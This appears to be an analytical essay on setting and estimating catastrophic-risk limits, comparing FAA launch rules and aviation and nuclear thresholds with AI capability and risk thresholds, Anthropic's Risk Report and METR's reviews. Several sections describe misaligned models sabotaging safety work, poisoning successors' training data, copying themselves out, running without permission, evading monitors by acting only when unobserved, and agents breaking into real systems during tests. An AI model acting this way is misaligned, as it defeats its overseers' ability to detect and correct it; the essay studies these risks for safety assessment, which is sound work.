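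How much the FAA raised the acceptable risk depended on which dangers a rocket posed, so comparing only the two numbers can be misleading. The permitted total more than tripled for a rocket that endangered people only through debris, but it rose only from 90 to 100 in a million for a rocket whose risk came equally from all three dangers.

The old figure came from the US Air Force. In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under that figure, the Air Force decided it could adopt the combined limit without harming public safety. NASA made a similar change, and the FAA followed them. Blue Origin, a rocket company, wanted a limit of 1 in 1,000, but the FAA refused because too few launches had taken place at risks above 1 in 10,000.

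The FAA also decided to express the limit to one significant figure. ACTA, a launch-risk analysis company, objected that an estimate of 149 in a million would now round down to 1 in 10,000 and pass, making the real limit about 50% higher than the Air Force's. The FAA replied that nobody can estimate launch risk precisely enough for the difference to mean anything. The Delta II rocket had failed 9 times in 227 launches, yet valid methods put its chance of failing on the next launch anywhere from under 2% to over 4%. For a new rocket whose only two flights succeeded, the FAA's method gives a 28% chance of failure, and there is about a one-in-five chance that the true figure is at least twice as high.

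This is a good argument against false precision, but it doesn't fully answer ACTA, because a regulator can still round uncertain estimates against the operator.

Another dispute was about how much of a flight one limit should cover. A spacecraft that reaches orbit has one limit for launch and another for reentry, because the operator makes a separate decision to bring it down. A suborbital flight has one limit for the whole trip, because the vehicle will come down without a further decision. SpaceX's Starship test flights from Texas almost reached orbit, and the FAA counted them as suborbital. According to the FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*, SpaceX asked for two limits of 1 in 10,000 instead of one. That would double the total permitted risk for the same rocket and route.

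The rules in force in August 2026, set out in the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, also limit the risk to any one member of the public to 1 in a million per launch. The limit for people who work at neighbouring sites is 1 in 100,000. A further rule covers failures that could hurt many people. One way to satisfy it is to show that any foreseeable failure, regardless of its probability, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened.

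The table shows how much these limits differ in what they cover.

| Activity | What the limit covers | Limit | Per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large passenger aircraft | One catastrophic failure condition | About 1 in a billion | Flight hour |
| British nuclear plant | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Plant-year |
| US rocket launch | Injury or death of any one member of the public | 1 in a million | Launch |
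| US rocket launch | Expected casualties among the whole public | 1 in 10,000 | Launch |
| Transport of dangerous substances, Britain | An accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000; acceptable at 1 in a million | Year |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | An accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | Year |

"One in a million" appears three times in the table with three different meanings. Someone who lived near a launch site with 50 launches a year could face a risk of up to 50 in a million per year without any launch exceeding its limit.

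### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Most limits on AI, including compute and capability thresholds, are not risk thresholds in this sense because they do not specify a probability of harm. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, its developer must have particular safeguards in place before going further.

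Koessler and colleagues regard training compute and capabilities as stand-ins for risk. Training compute is easy to measure and forecast, but it is a very rough guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capabilities are a better guide, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can get access to it and how well society is prepared. A risk threshold would take all of this into account. For example, a company might decide not to release any model that raised the annual chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

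Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they concern the harm society wants to prevent. A developer can follow its own policy exactly and still cause a disaster if it tests for the wrong capabilities. Risk thresholds also let companies compare different dangers on one scale. Without them, a company might unknowingly accept far more expected harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, and spend its safety budget in the wrong place. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimating the risks would solve this problem even without a limit, but a limit obliges companies to act on the estimates. It also leaves them free to find better safeguards, whereas a law requiring particular ones could soon be out of date.

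The main argument against acceptable-risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, which resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case against forecasts. Researchers don't fully understand how the models work or why they fail, and relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has countless uses, and its makers can't be held responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that a regulator can specify which harms count. For instance, it could include deaths in an attack that a model made possible and exclude harm to workers whom AI replaces.

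The effect on companies' incentives is harder to judge. A company that sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But it can try to lower the estimate instead, which is easy when the evidence is thin. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors about different steps of an attack. For a biological weapon, these steps might be having the idea, getting the material, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the total. But splitting the estimate can also compound errors. If five assessors each give half the true probability for their step, the product is 1/32 of the true probability.

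As with risk limits for rockets, the effect of an AI limit would depend on what it covered. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's planning cycle but could miss harm from a weapon that took years to build. Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit only the increase in risk, which requires choosing a baseline to measure it against.

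"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" concludes that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not settle them. It recommends that a company use risk thresholds to help set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. If risk estimates improve, the company can give risk thresholds more weight.

### From a risk tolerance to a test

Campos and colleagues describe how a developer could make this connection. The developer first chooses a risk tolerance, their term for a risk threshold, and then finds two things it can measure. A key risk indicator tracks how dangerous the model is, for example by its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work, for example by how often users get past them.

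The two indicators form an if-then rule. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, its developer must reach a particular level of security against theft of the model. The requirement is meant to keep the annual risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Choosing any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator fixes the third. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% chance of a major attack per year, and a model without safeguards would create a 20% chance. The safeguards must then stop 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, since 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If the next model raises the unprotected chance to 50%, they must stop 98%. A developer that can't achieve this must pause development. Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist against the worst risks. In practice, developers may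 have to take their safeguards as given and limit the model's capabilities instead.

A developer can also divide the tolerance among capabilities, accepting more risk from one, such as coding, if it accepts less from others. The Concorde total was similarly divided among 100 failure conditions, but here the developer chooses the shares according to its priorities and the expected benefits.

The weakest part of the scheme is the step from a test score to a probability of harm. Campos and colleagues propose asking experts questions such as which hacking tasks a model would have to master before it added ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company. They admit that test scores are hard to link to harm with current methods. Experts also disagree widely about AI risk, as the surveys show, so the choice of experts could affect the result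 as much as the model's test score does.

Campos and colleagues expect that developers will at first describe the harm in words and put a number only on its likelihood. They illustrate this with a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure, though they don't recommend that level. The figure is far above any in the table, but it covers a whole class of attacks, many of which might kill nobody.

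### What companies have promised

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They can define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how the model is used, so a company can keep the promise without stating a probability. The EU's AI Act calls for risk management in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks. Koessler and colleagues note that a risk threshold would be one way to achieve this.

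By June 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies based on capability thresholds. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues count them as capability thresholds because they don't specify how likely harm is. The researchers also criticise the companies for considering mostly whether a capability could cause great harm, and hardly considering how likely that is. This can make a threshold needlessly strict if few people could misuse the capability or society is well defended against it.

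In February 2025, Campos and colleagues wrote that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they propose. Every developer still sets one implicitly when it decides how many safeguards are enough, but outsiders can't tell what that tolerance is.

Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low" are closer to the aviation model, because they describe risk rather than capability. A company could turn such a rating into a limit by resolving to deploy a model only if its risk is low. Koessler and colleagues count such a rule as a risk threshold, but they found that regulators very rarely use limits expressed in words. Under a limit of this kind, a company and its critics can agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether its risk is "low".

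According to both papers, regulators should ultimately set the limits. A company that sets its own limit decides how much risk other people should bear, and it has a financial interest in that decision.

### What the Concorde method would need

The British calculation for Concorde started from a known rate of severe accidents. A regulator who tried to repeat it for AI would have no such rate, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that these frameworks are meant to prevent. The regulator could start instead from a rate that the public would accept, which is a political choice, but would still need a unit of exposure. Flight hours work as a unit because one is much like another, whereas a month of a chatbot answering homework questions has little in common with a month of a thousand AI agents writing code inside a laboratory.

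The next steps were to work out how much of the total came from aircraft systems and to divide that share among 100 failure conditions. For AI, nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the danger comes from misuse and how much from misaligned models, or a complete list of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Campos and colleagues want developers to keep looking for new ways this could happen, partly through open-ended attempts by outside experts to make a model do harm.

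Aviation figures also depend on failures being independent. Two backup systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours will fail together once in 100 million hours, but only if nothing can disable both at once. The FAA requires aircraft makers to look for common causes such as a fire, a burst tyre or a design error. An AI developer's safeguards may share a weakness that is harder to find. For example, if one AI model monitors another and both were trained the same way, they could have the same flaw.

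ONR doesn't apply its numerical approach to nuclear security, because an "intelligent adversary" acts deliberately and adapts, which makes the risk hard to quantify. It relies on qualitative judgements instead. Some of the danger from AI comes from adversaries of this kind, such as terrorists and criminals who use it. A misaligned model that was working to get around its controls would be another.

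Regulators can set a numerical limit even when data are scarce. The FAA applies one to new rockets that may have more than a one-in-four chance of failing. It can do this because engineers can calculate where the debris would fall, and operators can clear the area or end the flight early. Harm from an AI model could happen anywhere in the world, so nobody can clear the affected area beforehand.

Regulators can also check their limits against experience, as the Air Force did over 5,000 launches. AI models change too quickly for a comparable record to build up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the pace of change has prevented a stable scientific consensus, and that AI safety practices often don't fit established methods of managing risk.

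ONR distinguishes a hazard, which is anything with the potential to cause harm, from a risk, which is the chance that the harm happens. Its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) allows nuclear inspectors to concentrate on the hazard when it is high or when knowledge of the risk is uncertain. Capability thresholds apply much the same approach to AI, which is a reasonable way to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards while risk estimates are so poor. But a model can meet every such threshold without anyone having estimated how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

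## Forecasts for the world and estimates for one system

The law of total probability shows how a high forecast for AI in general and a low estimate for today's models can both be right. A forecaster divides the future into cases that can't occur together and that cover every possibility. She multiplies the probability of each case by the probability of catastrophe in that case, and adds up the results:

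P(catastrophe) = P(case 1) × P(catastrophe | case 1) + P(case 2) × P(catastrophe | case 2) + …

Suppose today's best model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. There is a 60% chance that someone deploys a far more capable system within ten years, and a 17% chance that this system causes a catastrophe if they do. To keep the sum short, assume that no other system is dangerous. The two cases are that someone deploys the more capable system and that nobody does:

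0.6 × (0.17 + 0.00001) + 0.4 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.102

The total is about 10.2%, and nearly all of it comes from a system that nobody has built yet. Today's model accounts for roughly a ten-thousandth of the total, so switching it off would still leave the figure at 10.2%. Hubinger's two statements, "above 10%" for the decade and "low" for present models, are therefore consistent.

Readers can infer very little about the present model from the total. If that model were a hundred times as dangerous, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would rise only to 10.3%. The assumptions about the future affect the total far more. Halving the 60% would halve it, so news about the pace of AI progress can change a forecast a great deal even if nobody has learned anything new about the models already in use.

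People who study these systems hold both views. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR, who expects that if AI systems kept speeding up AI research, the resulting systems would be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". In the same month, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

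The sum oversimplifies by treating the dangers of present and future systems as separate. If today's model secretly corrupted its successor's training, raising the 17% to 18%, the total would go up by 0.6 percentage points. That is 600 times the risk assigned to today's model in the example. Anthropic tries to count such harm. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the company gave priority to sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. It reasoned that a 50% increase in the risk of a catastrophe does about half as much expected harm as the original risk.

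An estimate of a present model's risk therefore depends partly on a forecast for the world. Two assessors might agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of committing sabotage that raises the probability of a later catastrophe by half. If one assessor thinks the catastrophe otherwise has a 10% probability, she estimates that the model adds a risk of 5 in a million. If the other thinks it has a 0.1% probability, the estimate is 5 in 100 million. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100 even though they agree about everything the model might do.

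### How Anthropic reached "low"

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* estimates risks from actual systems, and its section on misalignment concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. Model 2 was only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 overall, but thezvi notes a larger gap on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic rated the risks from misalignment, chemical and biological weapons, and automated research. It did not treat cyberattacks as a core threat, which thezvi finds odd.

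Anthropic considered eight pathways by which a misaligned model could make a later catastrophe more likely. A model could put less than full effort into safety research in general, or undermine particular safety projects. It could hide weaknesses in code for a later misaligned model to exploit, or poison that model's training data. It could copy itself to outside computers and operate there independently, or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. It could also undermine research at another large AI developer or distort decisions in a major government.

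For harm through these pathways, the company multiplied three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm which safeguards fail to stop

It did this for three kinds of misalignment. The first is known misalignment, which the company has reason to think its models have. The second is unknown misalignment that is pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour across many situations. The third is unknown misalignment that depends on a narrow context testers could easily miss. The table gives Anthropic's judgements.

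| Kind of misalignment | Before safeguards | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic described every factor in words, so readers have to choose their own numbers to multiply, and two readers who accept every judgement in the table could still get results that differ by a factor of 100. If "very unlikely" meant 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the product of the two factors in the bottom row would be 0.01 × (1 − 0.6), or 1 in 250. If "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10,000, the product would be 1 in 25,000.

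Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to work against their overseers without leaving traces. Anthropic's evidence is that its models reason poorly when they can't write their thoughts down, and are bad at leaving things out of their written reasoning or disguising their actions. If the models lack covert capabilities, the absence of alarming behaviour in tests and monitoring is good evidence that they aren't dangerously misaligned. Otherwise it is weak evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them.

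The case for the safeguards also relies on models leaving traces. As thezvi summarises it, a model would have to think about sabotage many times to succeed even once, and Anthropic would catch it at least once. This is persuasive if each attempt has an independent chance of being detected. With a 10% chance per attempt, the chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. But if a model could tell when nobody was monitoring it and acted only then, the chance of detection would be close to zero on every attempt, and Anthropic would be little more likely to catch it after 50 attempts than after one.

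Anthropic's record of catching misbehaviour is mixed. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to real systems. thezvi points out that the company had not noticed these at the time and looked for them only after OpenAI's agents had caused an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the July search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The last search is reassuring about how much Anthropic can find once it looks, but the January break-in had gone undetected for about seven months, which is too long for a safeguard to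 prevent harm.

To cover what the table leaves out, Anthropic also judged that its eight pathways were a sufficient account of the threat and that the risk of somebody deliberately engineering a misaligned model was low. thezvi rejects the first judgment, arguing that a company that lists dangers and prepares for each one has shown it can handle those dangers, which is weak evidence about the ones it didn't think of. He also points out that the second judgment rules out a total risk of "very low", because the total can't be smaller than any of its parts and one part is already "low".

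Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less sure of its arguments, not because they implied a higher risk. thezvi disputes several of Anthropic's claims, but thinks this uncertainty would justify "low" even for someone who accepted every claim.

### When the argument may be unsound

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the general reason for such an adjustment in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their main example was the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. When a scientist calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they pointed out, the figure is the probability of disaster if her argument is sound. A decision should depend on the probability of disaster, full stop, and that includes the chance that the argument is wrong:

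P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(unsound) × P(disaster | unsound)

Suppose a developer's argument puts the risk from a model at 1 in a million. There is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00005

or about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the developer's figure. About 98% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Improving the argument's own figure from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would barely change the total, whereas halving the chance of a mistake would almost halve it.

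An unsound argument for safety gives no reason to expect safety, but it doesn't mean that disaster will follow. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculation. They illustrate a faulty model with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the yield was 15 megatons. Factual errors about safeguards also matter, and Anthropic has had to correct an earlier rating of biological risk.

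An estimate of 1 in a million can be too high by at most 1 in a million, but it can be too low by far more, so allowing for error usually raises a very low estimate.

A second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses can make a very low estimate more credible, even when there is no service record like an aircraft's to test it against. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, and either one alone would establish a risk of 1 in a million, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. The overall risk in the example then falls to about 3.5 in a million. Anthropic's claims offer less protection than the same number of independent claims would, because several of them would fail together if its models had strong covert capabilities.

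The risk if the safety argument is unsound is the hardest figure to choose. The 1 in 1,000 in the example is an assumption, and the result is almost proportional to it. If the argument fails, an assessor has to rely on her general view of how dangerous such a model could be, and people disagree about this as widely as they do about p(doom). Suppose two assessors judge the developer's argument equally likely to be sound, but one thinks that a model with hidden aims would probably cause a disaster and the other thinks it would probably fail to cause one. The first will estimate a much higher overall risk.

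### METR's reviews and the pace of research

Outside reviewers can reduce the chance that an unsound argument goes unnoticed. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports with varying access. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Jurkovic and colleagues described METR's October review of the August misalignment section as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators deeper access. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the October verdict as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

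METR had much better evidence for its November review of the August section on automated research. Anthropic had given it a private version of the report and extensive internal data as part of a wider investigation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for that investigation, according to Mother Jones. Automated research is dangerous mainly because of what it could lead to. Anthropic warned in its February report that it could upset the balance of power within and between countries, and that AI systems with dangerous goals could use it to cause catastrophic harm.

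The reviewers accepted the rating but disputed whether the company had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is meant as an early warning. In August, according to a summary on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, and judged that its models did not meet the threshold. It was less confident than in earlier reports, because its best tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold.

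The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, far above the measured gain in overall progress. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who read her colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

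Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones reports that critics also doubt whether METR can hold the company to account while relying on it for access. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish also said he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

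Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies the threshold if the company observes or expects the acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement therefore didn't withdraw the "low" rating for the July models. METR had likewise judged that those models posed a low risk but might already have crossed a threshold.

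In the opening example, faster research raises the 60% by making it more likely that someone deploys a far more capable system within ten years. It may also raise the 17% by leaving less time to make that system safe. It doesn't change the 1 in 100,000 for today's model, but that estimate goes out of date sooner. By the time METR published its November review, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, which the August report didn't cover.

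### Forecasts that include the decision

An overall forecast takes account of what governments and companies will probably do about the danger. This makes it a poor basis for deciding what they should do. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that governments will enforce strict limits on AI. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% with the limits and 20% without them:

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.10

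Her overall forecast is 10%. Another forecaster might put the risk at 10% with or without limits. A legislator who hears "10%" from both can't tell that the first believes limits would cut the risk by a factor of 200 and the second thinks they would have no effect. A third forecaster could reach the same 10% because she expects limits to raise the risk, perhaps by moving development to less careful countries.

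Relying on the overall forecast can also defeat the forecast. Suppose the first forecaster becomes 95% confident that governments will enforce the limits. Her total falls to about 1.1%:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.011

If legislators took the lower figure as a sign that the limits were unnecessary and dropped them, the risk would be 20%. The forecast was low only because she expected them to act. A legislator should instead ask for two forecasts, one assuming the limits are in force and one assuming they aren't, and compare them.

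A developer can make the same mistake with an estimate for a single system. An executive who cited Anthropic's rating of "low" to justify cutting the company's monitoring budget would be relying on an estimate that would no longer apply after the cut.

### Observing a deployment and choosing one

Even a forecast that assumes a particular deployment may not give the risk of choosing it. Learning that somebody deployed a system is evidence about the system and the people who deployed it, but deciding to deploy a system doesn't create the facts, good or bad, that this evidence points to. Statisticians mark the difference with notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(catastrophe | deployed) is the probability of catastrophe after learning of a deployment, and P(catastrophe | do(deploy)) is the probability if someone brings the deployment about.

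A forecast for the world can differ a great deal from an estimate for one system. Suppose developers produce 1,000 models, of which 100 have a dangerous hidden flaw. A safety review stops 90 of the flawed models and passes all 900 sound ones, so developers deploy 910 models, 10 of them flawed. An outsider who knows only that a model is in use should give it about a 1.1% chance of having the flaw. But if the head of a company deploys a model without the review, the chance is 10%. She can't apply the 1.1% figure to her model, because that figure reflects a review that removed most of the flawed ones.

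A forecast that assumes deployment can also overstate the risk for a careful developer. In the opening example, the forecaster might have arrived at 17% by imagining how a far more capable system would probably come into use. If she pictured companies racing each other with little regulation, part of the 17% reflects the race. A developer that waited until it had strong safeguards, in a world with better rules, might face a much lower risk from a similar system. One that released the system during such a race might face a higher risk if its precautions were worse than those of the companies she pictured.

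The same caution applies to forecasts that compare different rates of AI progress. The experts on the LEAP panel thought an AI catastrophe by 2030 about twelve times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. A law that slowed progress would not necessarily divide the risk by twelve. Progress might be slow in the experts' scenario because AI had proved hard to improve, whereas a law could slow developers down while leaving the next large advance within easy reach of anyone who broke it. To estimate the law's effect, forecasters would have to assume it had passed and predict how developers would respond, which LEAP did not ask them to do in its scenarios.

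## Spreading a total risk over years and deployments

The simplest way to compare a ten-year forecast with the risk of a single release is to divide the forecast into equal parts. Suppose each exposure, such as a year or a deployment, has the same chance r of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The world gets through one exposure with probability 1 − r, and through n of them with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is therefore

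P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Solving for r gives the risk per exposure that would produce a given total:

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A total risk of 10% over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year. This is the hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. It is slightly more than 1% because each later year adds to the total only if no catastrophe has happened already. If the risk comes from deployments, and developers make 500 of them in the ten years, each has a risk of about 2.1 in 10,000.

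| Exposures | Risk of each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.05% | 10% |
| 500 deployments | 2.1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 500 deployments | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% |
| 500 deployments | 1 in a million | 0.05% |

Small risks can therefore add up to a large one. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that deploys a system and accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody uses the system's instructions to acquire a biological weapon. If 500 deployments each independently added that much risk, the total would be 4.9%.

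Multiplying the risk per exposure by the number of exposures gives almost the same answer when the total is small, like the 5% here, but fails when the total is large. For 20,000 deployments at a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, multiplication gives an impossible 200%, while the formula gives 86%.

Equal, independent risks are only one way to reach a given total. The general formula is

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

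where h₁ is the risk of the first exposure, and each later h is the risk of that exposure given that all the earlier ones went well. Many different sets of values produce a total of 10%, and somebody who forecasts only "10% in ten years" hasn't chosen among them. The next table gives four possibilities for 500 deployments, made at a rate of 50 a year.

| Assumption | Risk of the first deployment | Risk of the 500th, if all the others went well | Total |
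|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent risks | 2.1 in 10,000 | 2.1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| One cause shared by all | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Risk doubles every year | 2 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Constant but unknown risk, with an 80% chance that it is zero | 2.8 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 10% |

### One cause behind every failure

Suppose there is a 10% chance that every AI system above some level of capability is fatal, perhaps because the training methods that all developers use give such systems hidden aims, and a 90% chance that none is. The first deployment above that level carries the whole 10% risk. If it goes well, the other 499 are safe. Under a limit of 2.1 in 10,000 per deployment, the first deployment's risk would be about 475 times the limit, and all the rest would pass.

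A common cause of this kind might account for only part of the risk. If a shared flaw had a 9% chance of existing and independent failures made up the rest of the 10% total, the first deployment would still carry a risk of a little over 9%, and each later one about 2.2 in 100,000.

The total risk from several deployments also depends on how far their risks have common causes. Suppose that before any of 500 planned deployments happens, an assessor gives each a risk of 1 in 10,000. If either all of them would be fatal or none would, the total risk is also 1 in 10,000. If at most one could be fatal, the total is 5%. Without knowing what the systems have in common, she can only say that the total is between these two figures.

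If the total risk is 10% and all 500 deployments look equally risky beforehand, the risk of each could be anything from 2 in 10,000 to 10%, depending on how the risks are correlated. If they are independent, it is 2.1 in 10,000, almost the bottom of that range. Dividing a forecast equally among deployments therefore makes each one look about as safe as the forecast allows.

When a single failed deployment is enough to cause a catastrophe, a weakness shared by all the deployments makes it less likely that any of them fails, provided the risk of each stays the same. A shared weakness has the opposite effect on backup systems like those on aircraft, because a disaster there requires all of them to fail.

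*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence between the probabilities of different events. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for independent risks to combine two ways of breaking into a computer network, tricking an employee and exploiting a software flaw. Under that formula, if the first worked 20% of the time and the second 10%, the attacker would get in 28% of the time. But the two risks may not be independent, because a well-defended company may be good at stopping both. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem where their model adds up the harm from different kinds of attack as if they were separate, although stolen passwords can lead to a ransomware attack.

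### Rising risks and one-off transitions

A constant hazard rate is also a poor description if later systems are more dangerous than earlier ones. In the case where the risk of each deployment doubles every year, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.01% in the first year and about 5% in the tenth, assuming no catastrophe has happened before then. An even rate of 1.05% a year is about 100 times too high for the first year and about a fifth of the correct figure for the tenth.

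Published forecasts imply an annual risk that changes over time. Paul Christiano gives a 4% chance of an irreversible loss of control within one year and a 15% chance within three, which implies a hazard rate of about 5.9% a year in the second and third years. AIRO's launch forecasts for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity imply a risk of roughly 0.1% a year until 2030, just under 0.3% a year from 2030 to 2050, and about 0.14% a year in the second half of the century.

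One possible reason for a rise and then a fall is that most of the danger lies in the change to far more capable AI, rather than in living with it afterwards. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with the distinction between state risks and transition risks. A state risk comes from being in a situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving to a new situation and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The page suggests that AI may be the clearest example of a transition risk.

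In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. The surgery carries a much larger risk of death than a day without it, but the patient faces that risk only once, while the small daily risk of going without surgery accumulates.

A 10% risk over ten years grows to 19% over twenty years if it is a state risk with a constant hazard rate, but stays at 10% if it comes from a single transition that will be over within the first ten years.

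An annual figure for a transition risk can be correct but misleading. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the transition will happen in the next ten years and thinks each year is equally likely. If the transition has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, she should give each year a 1% chance of catastrophe. But the whole 10% risk falls in the year the transition happens, so the head of a company about to begin it needs to know the 10% figure.

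Waiting adds to a state risk, but it can reduce a transition risk if developers use the time to make the system safer. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs these two effects against each other. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard. For example, if the background hazard is 0.1% a year and a launch today would have a 90% chance of going well, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about 0.09 percentage points.

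Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence could arrive through many small advances and deployments, but he models it as one event for simplicity and expects his main points to carry over. They may well hold for the question of when to go ahead, but anyone setting a risk limit for each deployment would still have to work out which of the small steps carried the risk.

### When the hazard rate is unknown

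Even if the hazard rate is constant, nobody knows what it is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI poses no catastrophic risk and a 20% chance that the hazard rate is 6.7% a year, which compounds to 50% over ten years. Her total probability of catastrophe over the ten years is 0.2 × 50%, or 10%. Her probability for the first year should be 0.2 × 6.7%, or about 1.3%. Each year without a catastrophe makes the dangerous case less likely, so if the world reaches the tenth year, her probability for that year should be only about 0.8%.

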